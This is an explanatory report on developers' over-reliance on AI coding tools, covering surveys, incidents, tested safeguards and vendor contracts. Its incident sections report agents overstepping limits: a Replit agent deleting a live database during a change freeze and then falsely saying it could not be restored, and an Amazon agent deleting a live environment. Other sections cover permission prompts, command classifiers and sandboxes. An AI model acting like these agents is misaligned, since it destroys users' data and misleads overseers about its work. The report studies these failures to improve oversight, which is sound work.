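The Microsoft answers are about the future, and a developer who wants to approve everything may not do so on a given day. Three AI models, not the developers, assigned the levels on the scale by applying fixed rules to the written answers, and the majority decided. Two researchers who recoded the answers of 67 developers agreed closely with the models, which shows that the rules were clear. But a short answer may leave out a condition the writer took for granted. For example, someone who wrote that AI should handle all testing may have assumed that a person would still look at the results.

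The researchers emailed 8,000 developers and based the study on 448 of them, or 5.6%. Most of the others never replied. The researchers also excluded 412 people whose written answers had too little substance, so the remaining group had more to say about AI than the average employee.

Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, and two of the five researchers work there. A vendor can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish, and its employees may hesitate to criticise a product that their managers promote, though the survey's anonymity helps. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that a company so keen on AI would push answers towards more autonomy for the tools, so the reluctance they found is probably genuine. That argument is reasonable for the main finding, that most developers want to keep the final say. It gives less reason to believe the 16% for full automation, which could be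 lower at companies that don't sell AI tools. Surveys in which a vendor reports how much its own product helps deserve more suspicion, because the likely bias favours the reported result.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Reviewing an agent's code doesn't cover everything the agent does. While it works, an agent may ask for permission to run a command, read a file of passwords or change a live database. A command that deletes customer records doesn't show up in the code a reviewer sees later, so someone has to judge it before it runs.

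Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these respondents, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was highest for connecting to the internet or outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

Respondents who reviewed an agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

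Many requests are harmless and familiar, so approving one without studying it isn't always over-reliance. But the habit is risky when it extends to passwords and production systems. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve nearly all the requests they get, so a dangerous one would probably come after a long run of routine approvals.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. A similar gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

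The survey can't establish that warnings make people careless, because it took place at one point in time and the habit may have come first. Some developers may know of an incident because they approved something they shouldn't have. A tendency to choose strong answers could also produce this pattern, although the result held when the researchers excluded people who gave the same answer for all seven actions. The finding is still evidence against the hope that awareness alone will make people read what they approve. In the cost model, knowing that agents cause accidents may raise a developer's estimate of the risk, but it doesn't make a permission request any quicker to understand.

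Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line display of what changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. These developers may simply be more careful. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, unlike a bare request to run a command.

Researchers who run surveys like this one also have to check that a person filled them in. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded 251 because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast, and five because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. One discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be:". This strict screening probably removed some honest developers who were in a hurry, and who may also hurry when they approve commands. All the very fast answers came from respondents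 found through social media and referrals rather than a paid research panel, but the main results pointed the same way in both groups.

### What would earn agents more freedom

Developers mostly step in because an agent has misunderstood them. In the same survey, 65% said they intervened when the agent got the task wrong or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. They wanted agents to stop and ask at similar points, such as when the instructions were ambiguous (57%) or before changes to critical or security-sensitive code (65%).

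Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 written answers into four groups, and an answer could belong to more than one group.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 66% | Getting the work right, fitting it to the project |
| Visibility | 35% | A record of actions, reasons for each change |
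| Limits | 34% | Control over what the agent can read, change or delete |
| Reversibility | 19% | Restoring an earlier version, working in an isolated copy |

In 59% of the answers, people asked for at least one of the last three. One respondent would give agents far more leeway if the agents couldn't easily cause "a large, silent failure".

These wishes affect different parts of the decision about when to check. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, a readable record of its actions makes checking easier, and limits and reversibility reduce the damage from mistakes that get through. Limits and reversibility help even when nobody is paying attention, which matters if half of developers sometimes approve code they don't understand. But a faulty change still does harm until somebody notices and undoes it, and undoing it doesn't make a leaked password secret again.

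## Reported incidents and what they show

Some of the best-known evidence of over-reliance comes from reports of particular accidents. Unlike the experiments, these accidents involved live systems and real customers. A single report can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how common the failure is, because nobody reports the days when nothing goes wrong. It also can't show whether people would have done better without AI, because nobody did the same work without it.

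Most accounts also come from someone with a stake in them, such as a vendor, an angry customer or a security company that sells protection against the fault it found.

| Case | Work delegated to AI | Missing check | Damage | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an app, with access to live data | Nothing enforced the order to stop making changes | Loss of a company database, later recovered | The customer blamed the tool, and the vendor accepted fault |
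| Amazon's cloud, December 2025 | Changes to a live system | A second person's approval | An outage of 13 hours, or a "brief" one | Press reports blamed the AI tool, Amazon blamed user error |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Advice to an engineer | Comparing the advice with a current source | Unclear | Internal notes mentioned AI, Amazon blamed user error |
| Moltbook, January 2026 | A whole website | A test of who could read the database | Exposure of 1.5 million credentials | The finder blamed building by prompt alone |
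| react-codeshift, January 2026 | Instructions for other agents | Looking up a package name | None known | The finder blamed copying without review |
| Figma, mid-2024 | First drafts of app screens | Vetting the tool's example designs | A withdrawn feature | The chief executive blamed a rushed deadline |

### Agents with access to live systems

Replit's platform builds and runs apps from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out its agent and had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The freeze was evidently an instruction that the software did not enforce.

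The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it by hand. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback function that also covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that the deletion would have happened anyway, but that it had been a mistake to rely on what the agent said about it. Over-reliance explains the deletion less well than it explains why Lemkin believed the agent's false report, which was like those that Yang and colleagues studied.

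The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which news coverage emphasized, is poor evidence of why it ran the commands. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, neither of which depends on the customer paying attention.

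Amazon disputes most of the press coverage of a similar case. In mid-December 2025, engineers at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let its Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder. AWS told Reuters that the event was brief and blamed user error, The Standard reported.

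In its public reply, Amazon said the interruption affected only a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It said no customer had asked about the interruption. It attributed the cause to a role with the wrong access rights, "not AI", and said the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

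Both explanations of the December outage can be true. Excessive access explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same access could have made the same change, though perhaps not without asking a colleague first. Amazon was the vendor, the employer and the user, and because it sells Kiro to other companies, it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error". After the outage, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems, a safeguard that works under either explanation.

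In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 files a second. At that rate, someone watching the screen would lose thousands of files before they could react, so backups and limited permissions would help more than vigilance.

### Wrong advice and a disputed cause

Amazon's online shop had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. One locked shoppers out of checkout and their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Eva Roytburg, 2026) describes the dispute over the cause. An internal document prepared for a meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which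 saw both versions.

Amazon says one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It didn't say which incident this was, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool contributed to the six-hour outage or to something minor.

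Even by Amazon's account, this was a commission error, since the engineer made a mistake by following the tool. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the old wiki page directly, but a wiki page usually shows the date of its last edit, which an AI summary may leave out.

The deleted reference is harder to interpret, because Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or someone may have removed a guess that turned out to be wrong. A note to staff from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, suggests that managers were worried about AI. According to CNBC, whose report Roytburg cites, Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

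Incident databases can record one side of a dispute as a data point. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, and its summary is labelled as AI-generated. The summary blames inadequate review of AI-generated code for outages in both Amazon's shop and AWS. Amazon denies both that AI-written code played any part and that the March incidents involved AWS. A researcher who counted entries to estimate how often AI-written code causes outages would include this one.

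### A website whose founder wrote no code

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, built it by "vibe coding", or telling an AI what he wanted, and said he "didn't write one line of code". Researchers at the security company Wiz needed only minutes to find that anyone could read and change its database.

Moltbook's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a database key. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Supabase, the database service, designed this key to be public, provided that the site's owner also sets rules about which rows each user may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to everything in the database, including 35,000 email addresses, about 4,000 private conversations and 1.5 million tokens that would let an attacker take over agents' accounts.

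A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) gave a lower figure of more than 6,000 owners' email addresses. The two counts are consistent if Wiz's total includes the 29,631 people it found on a waiting list for another Moltbook product.

The Moltbook fault was a typical silent defect. The site worked, and nobody could have noticed the fault by using it normally. Finding it took a single request for another user's data, made as a stranger, but someone had to know that this was worth trying. Moltbook's first fix came about an hour and a half after Wiz reported the problem, but strangers could still change posts. Closing the remaining gaps took three more fixes over the next hour and a half.

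Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters the flaw was a classic byproduct of vibe coding. Schlicht didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Another Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps, but didn't say how many it had examined or compare them with apps that people wrote themselves. Human programmers leave security holes too, as they did in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues.

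Vibe coding clearly changed who could launch such a site. Someone who couldn't have written Moltbook unaided put it in front of thousands of people within days, without learning about access rules. Wiz suggests that AI tools could turn these rules on by default when they create a database, in which case the vendor could probably prevent this fault with less effort than anyone else.

### Packages that don't exist

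Programmers often install packages of reusable code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns which fake names the models recommend can register one and upload malicious code under it, which is known as slopsquatting. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews a first upload.

Until somebody registers the package name, installation fails and the developer knows something is wrong. Once an attacker has registered it, installation succeeds. A developer who checks only that the package exists will find the attacker's upload and be reassured.

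*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, examined 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. When the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had led to an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, while 39% never came back. The names that keep coming back are the useful ones to an attacker, who can predict that other people's assistants will recommend them.

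Newer measurements depend heavily on the models:

| Source | Models | Invented share of packages named |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial, 2023–24 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open-source, 2023–24 | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five from leading vendors, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight, some very small, Python only | 24.7% |

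The third row comes from Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), and the last from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). The best models of early 2026 invented packages almost as often as the best of 2024, and small models that people can run on their own computers may still invent a quarter of the packages they name.

These rates depend on how researchers count. Churilov's figures fell by about a fifth after live checks of the registries replaced old lists of names. Some names counted as invented came from correct code, because a package can be installed under one name and imported under another. In the study of small models, the average would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7% if the researchers had counted as invented the modules that come with Python, which aren't in the registry. Both studies tested models that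 answered without looking anything up. An agent that can search the registry should make fewer of these mistakes, though it could still find an attacker's package there.

Churilov also found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented package names within about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Most of the others contained files that Churilov didn't inspect, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. If 5% of recommended packages are invented and 1% of those names get registered, roughly one recommendation in 2,000 leads to a package that somebody created after the model invented its name. An attacker could beat this average by registering the most common invented names, such as the 104 that all five models produced.

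Churilov's list of those common names was accidentally public for six months. Nobody registered them noticeably faster than other names, but the comparison was so small that it could only have detected a rise from about 1% to 10% or more. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

Invented package names can spread without an attacker. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traced one in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. In October 2025, someone added 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents to a public project, apparently without reviewing them. At least two included a command to run "react-codeshift", an invented blend of two real package names. By January 2026, 237 projects contained the command, mostly because people had copied the whole original project. One project contained a Japanese translation of the instructions.

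Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could and uploaded an empty package. After the automated downloads that every new package gets on its first day, it drew one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is likely, although download counts don't show who or what made the request. In an earlier test, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered the invented name "huggingface-cli" with a harmless package and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

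### Reports of bugs that don't exist

Models can invent security flaws as well as packages. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, paid people to report security flaws. In mid-2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of the reports were AI-generated junk. About 5% of the reports received that year had identified a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

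The people who sent these reports had used AI assistants to search for bugs and had not confirmed the results. Several maintainers might then spend hours showing that a detailed, confident report described no real bug. A reward scheme that pays for valid reports and has no penalty for false ones encourages people to send many reports without checking them. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers complained about low-effort submissions from newcomers, which place a similar burden on reviewers even where no money is involved.

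AI can't fully explain the bad reports, because people also wrote some without it, and the rewards attracted both kinds. In autumn 2025, Stenberg praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of real problems in curl and had reviewed the results before sending them.

### A near-copy of a famous app

In June 2024, Figma, whose software many professional designers use, released Make Designs, a tool that drafted an app's screens from a written request. Within days, the app developer Andy Allen showed that requests for a weather app produced close copies of Apple's iPhone weather app. Figma then withdrew the tool.

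Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, denied that the company had trained its AI design tool on customers' designs and took the blame for pushing staff to meet a deadline. The company later said it had added new example screens shortly before the launch without vetting them carefully enough, and that some resembled real apps. The tool assembled its drafts from this material. Figma brought the tool back that autumn under a different name.

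Allen spotted the copying because almost every app designer knows Apple's weather app. A designer, a client and a developer could all have missed a near-copy of an obscure app. The missing check was therefore partly the vendor's to make, because users couldn't see which examples the tool was drawing on. The case is weak evidence of how often image and interface generators copy, since the copies people recognise are mostly of famous work.

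### Confidential code and unapproved tools

In spring 2023, Samsung found that staff had put sensitive source code into ChatGPT, and it banned such tools on company devices. The employees wanted help with their work but hadn't checked whether the company allowed the code to leave its own computers, a problem unrelated to the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Samsung worried that it couldn't easily retrieve or delete code stored on another company's servers. It gave no evidence that the code had reached a competitor.

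Many vendors now sell business versions of their assistants with promises about how they handle customers' data, so pasting code into an approved assistant may not break any rules. But the habit of putting secrets into chats has continued since the Samsung case. Some of the private messages that Wiz found on Moltbook contained OpenAI keys in plain text, which anyone could have used at the owner's expense. The people or agents who sent them couldn't have known that the site's database was open, but they didn't need to put a working key in a message.

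Incident reports are even less informative about employees who use AI tools without approval. A deleted database is hard to hide, but a developer who pastes code into a personal AI account causes no visible failure and has good reason not to mention it. If the resulting code is sound, it goes through review like any other. The employer may learn about this only after a leak, when it has to find out what staff shared and with which company.

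## Tests of ways to improve checking

Some safeguards, such as Replit's separation of test databases from live ones, work even when nobody is paying attention. Others are meant to improve people's checking, by making faults easier to see or by making people think before they accept an answer. Researchers first tested several of these on decisions unrelated to code.

### Explaining the answer or delaying it

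Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explaining how an AI reached its answers helps people reject the wrong ones. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On each task the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so copying its answers wasn't the best strategy. Some workers saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the answer.

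Explanations produced no significant gain in accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence figure and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did no better than those generated by software.

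Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for a second answer when the AI had low confidence in its first. People then agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one.

Explanations looked useful in earlier studies because the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made those people agree with the AI more would have raised their scores, and always agreeing would have raised them further. In the maze experiments, explanations helped because people could quickly see whether the suggested path ran into a wall, whereas a list of the words that influenced an AI's answer gives people no similar way to check it.

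Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

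When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With an extra step, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the extra steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Across all the questions, though, people were about as accurate with the extra step (57%) as without it (56%). The step must therefore have made them less accurate when the AI was right, perhaps because they rejected good suggestions. They also found the system more complex with the extra step. The three kinds of extra step didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a short wait.

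Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but a programmer who had to write a solution before seeing the AI's would lose most of the benefit of using it. A quicker version is to write down the expected result of a test before running the agent's code. For the billing function, the programmer might work out by hand what a member owes after a charge and a refund.

### Showing programmers where to look

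A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An editor could highlight the tokens that had a low probability, to show programmers where mistakes may be more likely. The highlights can miss a mistake that had a high probability, and they can mark a good variable name because another good name was about as probable.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared these highlights with highlights of the code that programmers were likely to change. Thirty employees of a large technology company spent up to ten minutes repairing each of three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex.

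| | No highlights | Low-probability code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People worked significantly faster with highlights on code likely to be edited than with highlights on low-probability code. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The low-probability highlights often marked harmless words, such as the keyword that begins a function, and missed obvious errors, such as a wrong function name.

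The researchers chose the likely-edit highlights by asking six other programmers to fix the same three programs and marking whatever at least four of them changed. A real tool wouldn't have this information for new code, so the experiment shows what good highlights could do, but not that a tool can produce them.

Even these highlights could mislead a programmer who assumed they were complete. In one program, they marked a single surplus zero. Deleting it was enough to pass every test, but the program still failed in a case the tests didn't cover.

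An editor can also make it easier to see what code does. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that shows the value of each variable beside the line that sets it and updates the display after every edit. Without it, a programmer has to add print commands and rerun the program to see the same values.

The study had 17 participants, most of them students, and 8 of them used the display. The assistant used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. In one task, participants had to find the most common pair of letters in a string and settle ties alphabetically. All five of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and three of the nine people without the display submitted a wrong answer without noticing. One of them had relied on a comment that said the code settled ties alphabetically, which it didn't. In the other task, three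 people without the display ran out of time before they had worked out which suggestions were right.

Nobody with the display failed in either way. But with so few people, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five on each task (p = .206), so it's still unproven that live values reduce over-reliance. The display didn't significantly change how long people took.

It also shows only what happens with the inputs someone has chosen. The string in the first task contained a tie, so the fault was visible. If a programmer tests the billing function without a refund, every value on the screen will look right.

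### Asking for security, and warning when it is missing

Developers often leave security out of their requests, so the simplest remedy is to ask for it. For *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) hired 80 freelance developers in 2024 to write the part of a website that registers new users. They randomly assigned the developers to four groups: told to use an AI tool, told to store passwords securely, told to do both, or given neither instruction. All four groups were free to use AI. They scored the security of the password storage from 0 to 7.

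If a developer handed in a program that stored passwords unprotected, the researchers asked for a secure version. The final scores include these revisions.

| Instruction | First version, average | Final version, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Do both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Giving developers one sentence about security significantly raised the scores of their first versions, with or without an instruction to use AI. Developers seem to have needed the sentence more than they realised. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely anyway, but only six of the 40 who didn't receive it protected the passwords at all in their first version.

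The later reminder also worked well, but only because the researchers had already inspected each program and found the fault. Of the 41 developers who received it, 35 revised their work. Most of the other six believed the passwords were safe, but their programs had only encoded them in a form that anyone can reverse.

This tested stating a requirement first, not writing tests first. Writing tests before the code might help for a similar reason, since it makes a developer decide what the program must do before seeing a plausible answer. The tests would still miss any requirement the developer hadn't thought of. According to *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026), earlier studies found that mentioning security in the prompt doesn't consistently remove weaknesses across tasks and models.

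A tool can also warn developers about a particular suggestion. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelancers a chatbot rigged to recommend MD5, an outdated method of password protection that attackers can crack quickly. The experiment had 76 participants and tested security prompts, warnings about the AI's advice and published guidelines on storing passwords.

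All three made developers more aware of security, and Bappy and colleagues note that the prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code. But 32% of the developers notified that the advice was insecure still accepted a weak method, often confident that it was secure. The conditions favoured the warnings because the chatbot's advice was in fact bad. Developers would learn to ignore a tool that also warned about sound code, like the code scanner whose alarms are mostly false.

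### Why permission prompts lose attention

Most of a coding agent's permission requests are routine. Anthropic says users pay less attention to each request as they approve more, a problem it calls approval fatigue. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's requests is not enough by itself to confirm this.

Hyrax also describes a trial that Anthropic ran with dangerous commands. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Its success rate stayed flat as sessions went on, so the testers' decline is unlikely to be because later commands were harder to recognise.

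The classifier is part of auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It missed 116 of the dangerous commands and people missed 910, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many in auto mode for the same number to get through. These figures don't show how often the classifier blocks safe commands, and they come from the company that sells the tool. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Those customers chose to adopt it, so auto mode may not be the cause. If it is, it moves some of the burden from approving commands to reviewing code.

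Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve commands by reflex. They may also reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with. The most common reason developers give for stepping in is to correct a misunderstanding, and a plan lets them do that before the agent has done the work.

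A sandbox reduces the need for approval by limiting what an agent can do. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in the project folder but blocks internet access unless the user allows it, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic says this cut permission requests by 84%. People might pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them, but the figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

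Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxes take work to maintain because users have to configure each new capability. The built-in sandbox restricts the commands an agent runs but not some of its other tools, and Anthropic warns that an agent with internet access can still leak whatever it can read. Neither sandboxes nor backups stop a developer from merging incorrect code, such as a billing function that ignores refunds.

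### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer might catch that kind of fault. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made their reviews faster.

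People who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the number of pull requests than others did, possibly because those with the most to review were the first to turn to AI. Among respondents, 54% said AI reviewers missed important issues at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Newman and colleagues collected useful strategies for every major problem with AI review except this one.

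In a survey, the most popular remedy that didn't depend on AI review was for authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to. 27% of respondents put it among the two most helpful practices they had used or seen. It shifts some of the work of checking back to the author, and it may spare reviewers from finding faults the author could have caught quickly. But only 9% of those invited responded, and the survey recorded what people found helpful, not how many faults they caught. The practice could also become a formality if authors just have the agent approve its own code.

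AI reviewers can also trust another tool's claims. Liu and Gao found that false assurances led models to miss real vulnerabilities, so they tried to make the models more sceptical. Instructions in the prompt didn't work reliably. The most promising one, which told the model to treat assurances as claims to verify, failed when they repeated the test on new code.

Having the model check each assurance against the code in a separate step worked better. Showing the model which assurances had failed then raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A second model improved by about half as much, a gain that could be due to chance. The extra step uses more computing, but a team can have a program do it every time, which is hard to require of a busy reviewer.

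### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies hold comprehension audits, meetings of up to 90 minutes that would test staff's understanding of their work instead of testing the code. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important part of the work, at least one of them would have to explain how it works and why they built it that way.

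The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company couldn't release anything that depended on the work until somebody had fixed the gap in understanding. A team that failed repeatedly could have its right to release suspended. Individuals would face no discipline. Staff would get too little notice to learn the material just for the audit.

Seventeen audits a quarter would take up to about 25 hours of meetings, plus the auditors' preparation, which includes reading the code and experimental results. Auditors would also need the same expertise as the people they question and long-term access to the company's secrets.

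The audits are untested, but some evidence supports the ideas behind them. Martin-Lopez and colleagues showed that questions about people's own code can reveal a loss of understanding after they use AI. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A trial would still have to show that audits reduce faults, because someone can explain a program well without noticing a mistake in it.

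### Which remedies have the best evidence

The ranking below reflects how well researchers have tested each remedy, not how much it could achieve. Sandboxes rank low because the evidence for them is a count of prompts, although they may prevent more damage than any remedy ranked above them. Explanations are not ranked because the largest test found no gain from them, though they can help when they make an answer much easier to verify.

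| Remedy | Best result | AI in the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the security requirement | Much safer first versions from 80 developers | Developers' own choice, 2024 | One kind of task |
| 2. Add a step before the AI's answer | Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48% | Simulated, around 2021 | No programming, no overall gain in accuracy |
| 3. Screen commands automatically | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands, people 13.6% | Claude Code, 2026 | The vendor's own trial |
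| 4. Have an AI reviewer verify each claim separately | 12 points more accurate | Current models, 2026 | Clear gain for one model of two |
| 5. Warn about insecure advice | More awareness, but 32% still accepted weak code | Rigged chatbot, 2025 | Advice was always bad |
| 6. Highlight likely edits | About a minute faster than low-probability highlights | Codex, 2022 | Needed other people's corrections |
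| 7. Show live values | No failures among 8 people | text-davinci-003, 2022 | Could be chance |
| 8. Use a sandbox | 84% fewer permission requests | Claude Code | No measure of harm prevented |
| 9. Have authors review their own work first | Among the top two remedies for 27% | Various, 2026 | Opinions only |
| 10. Audit comprehension | None | None | Untested |

The table leaves out two findings that are too weak to rank. People seemed to be briefly more alert after a visible failure, and designers had more trust in the TW-AI prototype.

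The results for highlights and live values are the most likely to be out of date, because they came from tests with models whose mistakes were often easy to spot once someone looked in the right place. Current agents make fewer such mistakes and change more files at once, so a display that helps people check one function may be less useful for a large pull request. The evidence on stating requirements should stay relevant longer, because even a much stronger model has to guess at requirements it isn't given.

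## What vendor contracts and platform records say about responsibility

The contract users accept when they sign up for an AI assistant sets how much of the loss from a fault the vendor will bear. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 such documents for nine coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Vendors generally give users any rights the vendors hold in the output, but leave users responsible for whether it is correct and legal to use.

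The contracts also limit what vendors owe. Vendors mostly disclaim warranties, which are promises that a product will meet some standard, and supply the tool "as is", so a buggy function doesn't in itself break a promise. A liability cap is the most that one side can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim, often including legal costs, and either side can give one. Replit, for instance, requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of its platform. If a freelancer's Replit app leaks personal data and the victims sue Replit, the freelancer may have to pay Replit's costs.

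Treude argues that these contracts treat whatever an agent does as something the user did. That made sense when assistants finished a line of code at a time, but it fits less well when an agent plans and carries out a large change. At least one vendor, OpenAI, has since addressed agents directly. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make people who use its "agentic features" responsible for the agents' actions and require them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". That is close to saying that users must not over-rely on agents, but it leaves them to work out how much oversight is enough. The clause doesn't mention Codex by name, and a separate clause on Codex warns only that the code it generates may be subject to other people's licences.

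The contracts also define some kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, prohibit presenting output as human-made when it wasn't. A designer who sells a generated illustration as hand-drawn breaks this rule even if the client is satisfied. Users must also warrant that they have the rights to everything they put in, so a designer who uploads a client's unreleased photos without permission breaches both OpenAI's terms and the contract with the client.

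### Individual and business plans

OpenAI and Anthropic make the user responsible for evaluating output in both their individual and business contracts. The two types of contract differ more in what happens after a fault.

| | Anthropic, individuals | Anthropic, businesses | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None | None | None | The service will match its documentation |
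| Cap on the vendor's liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
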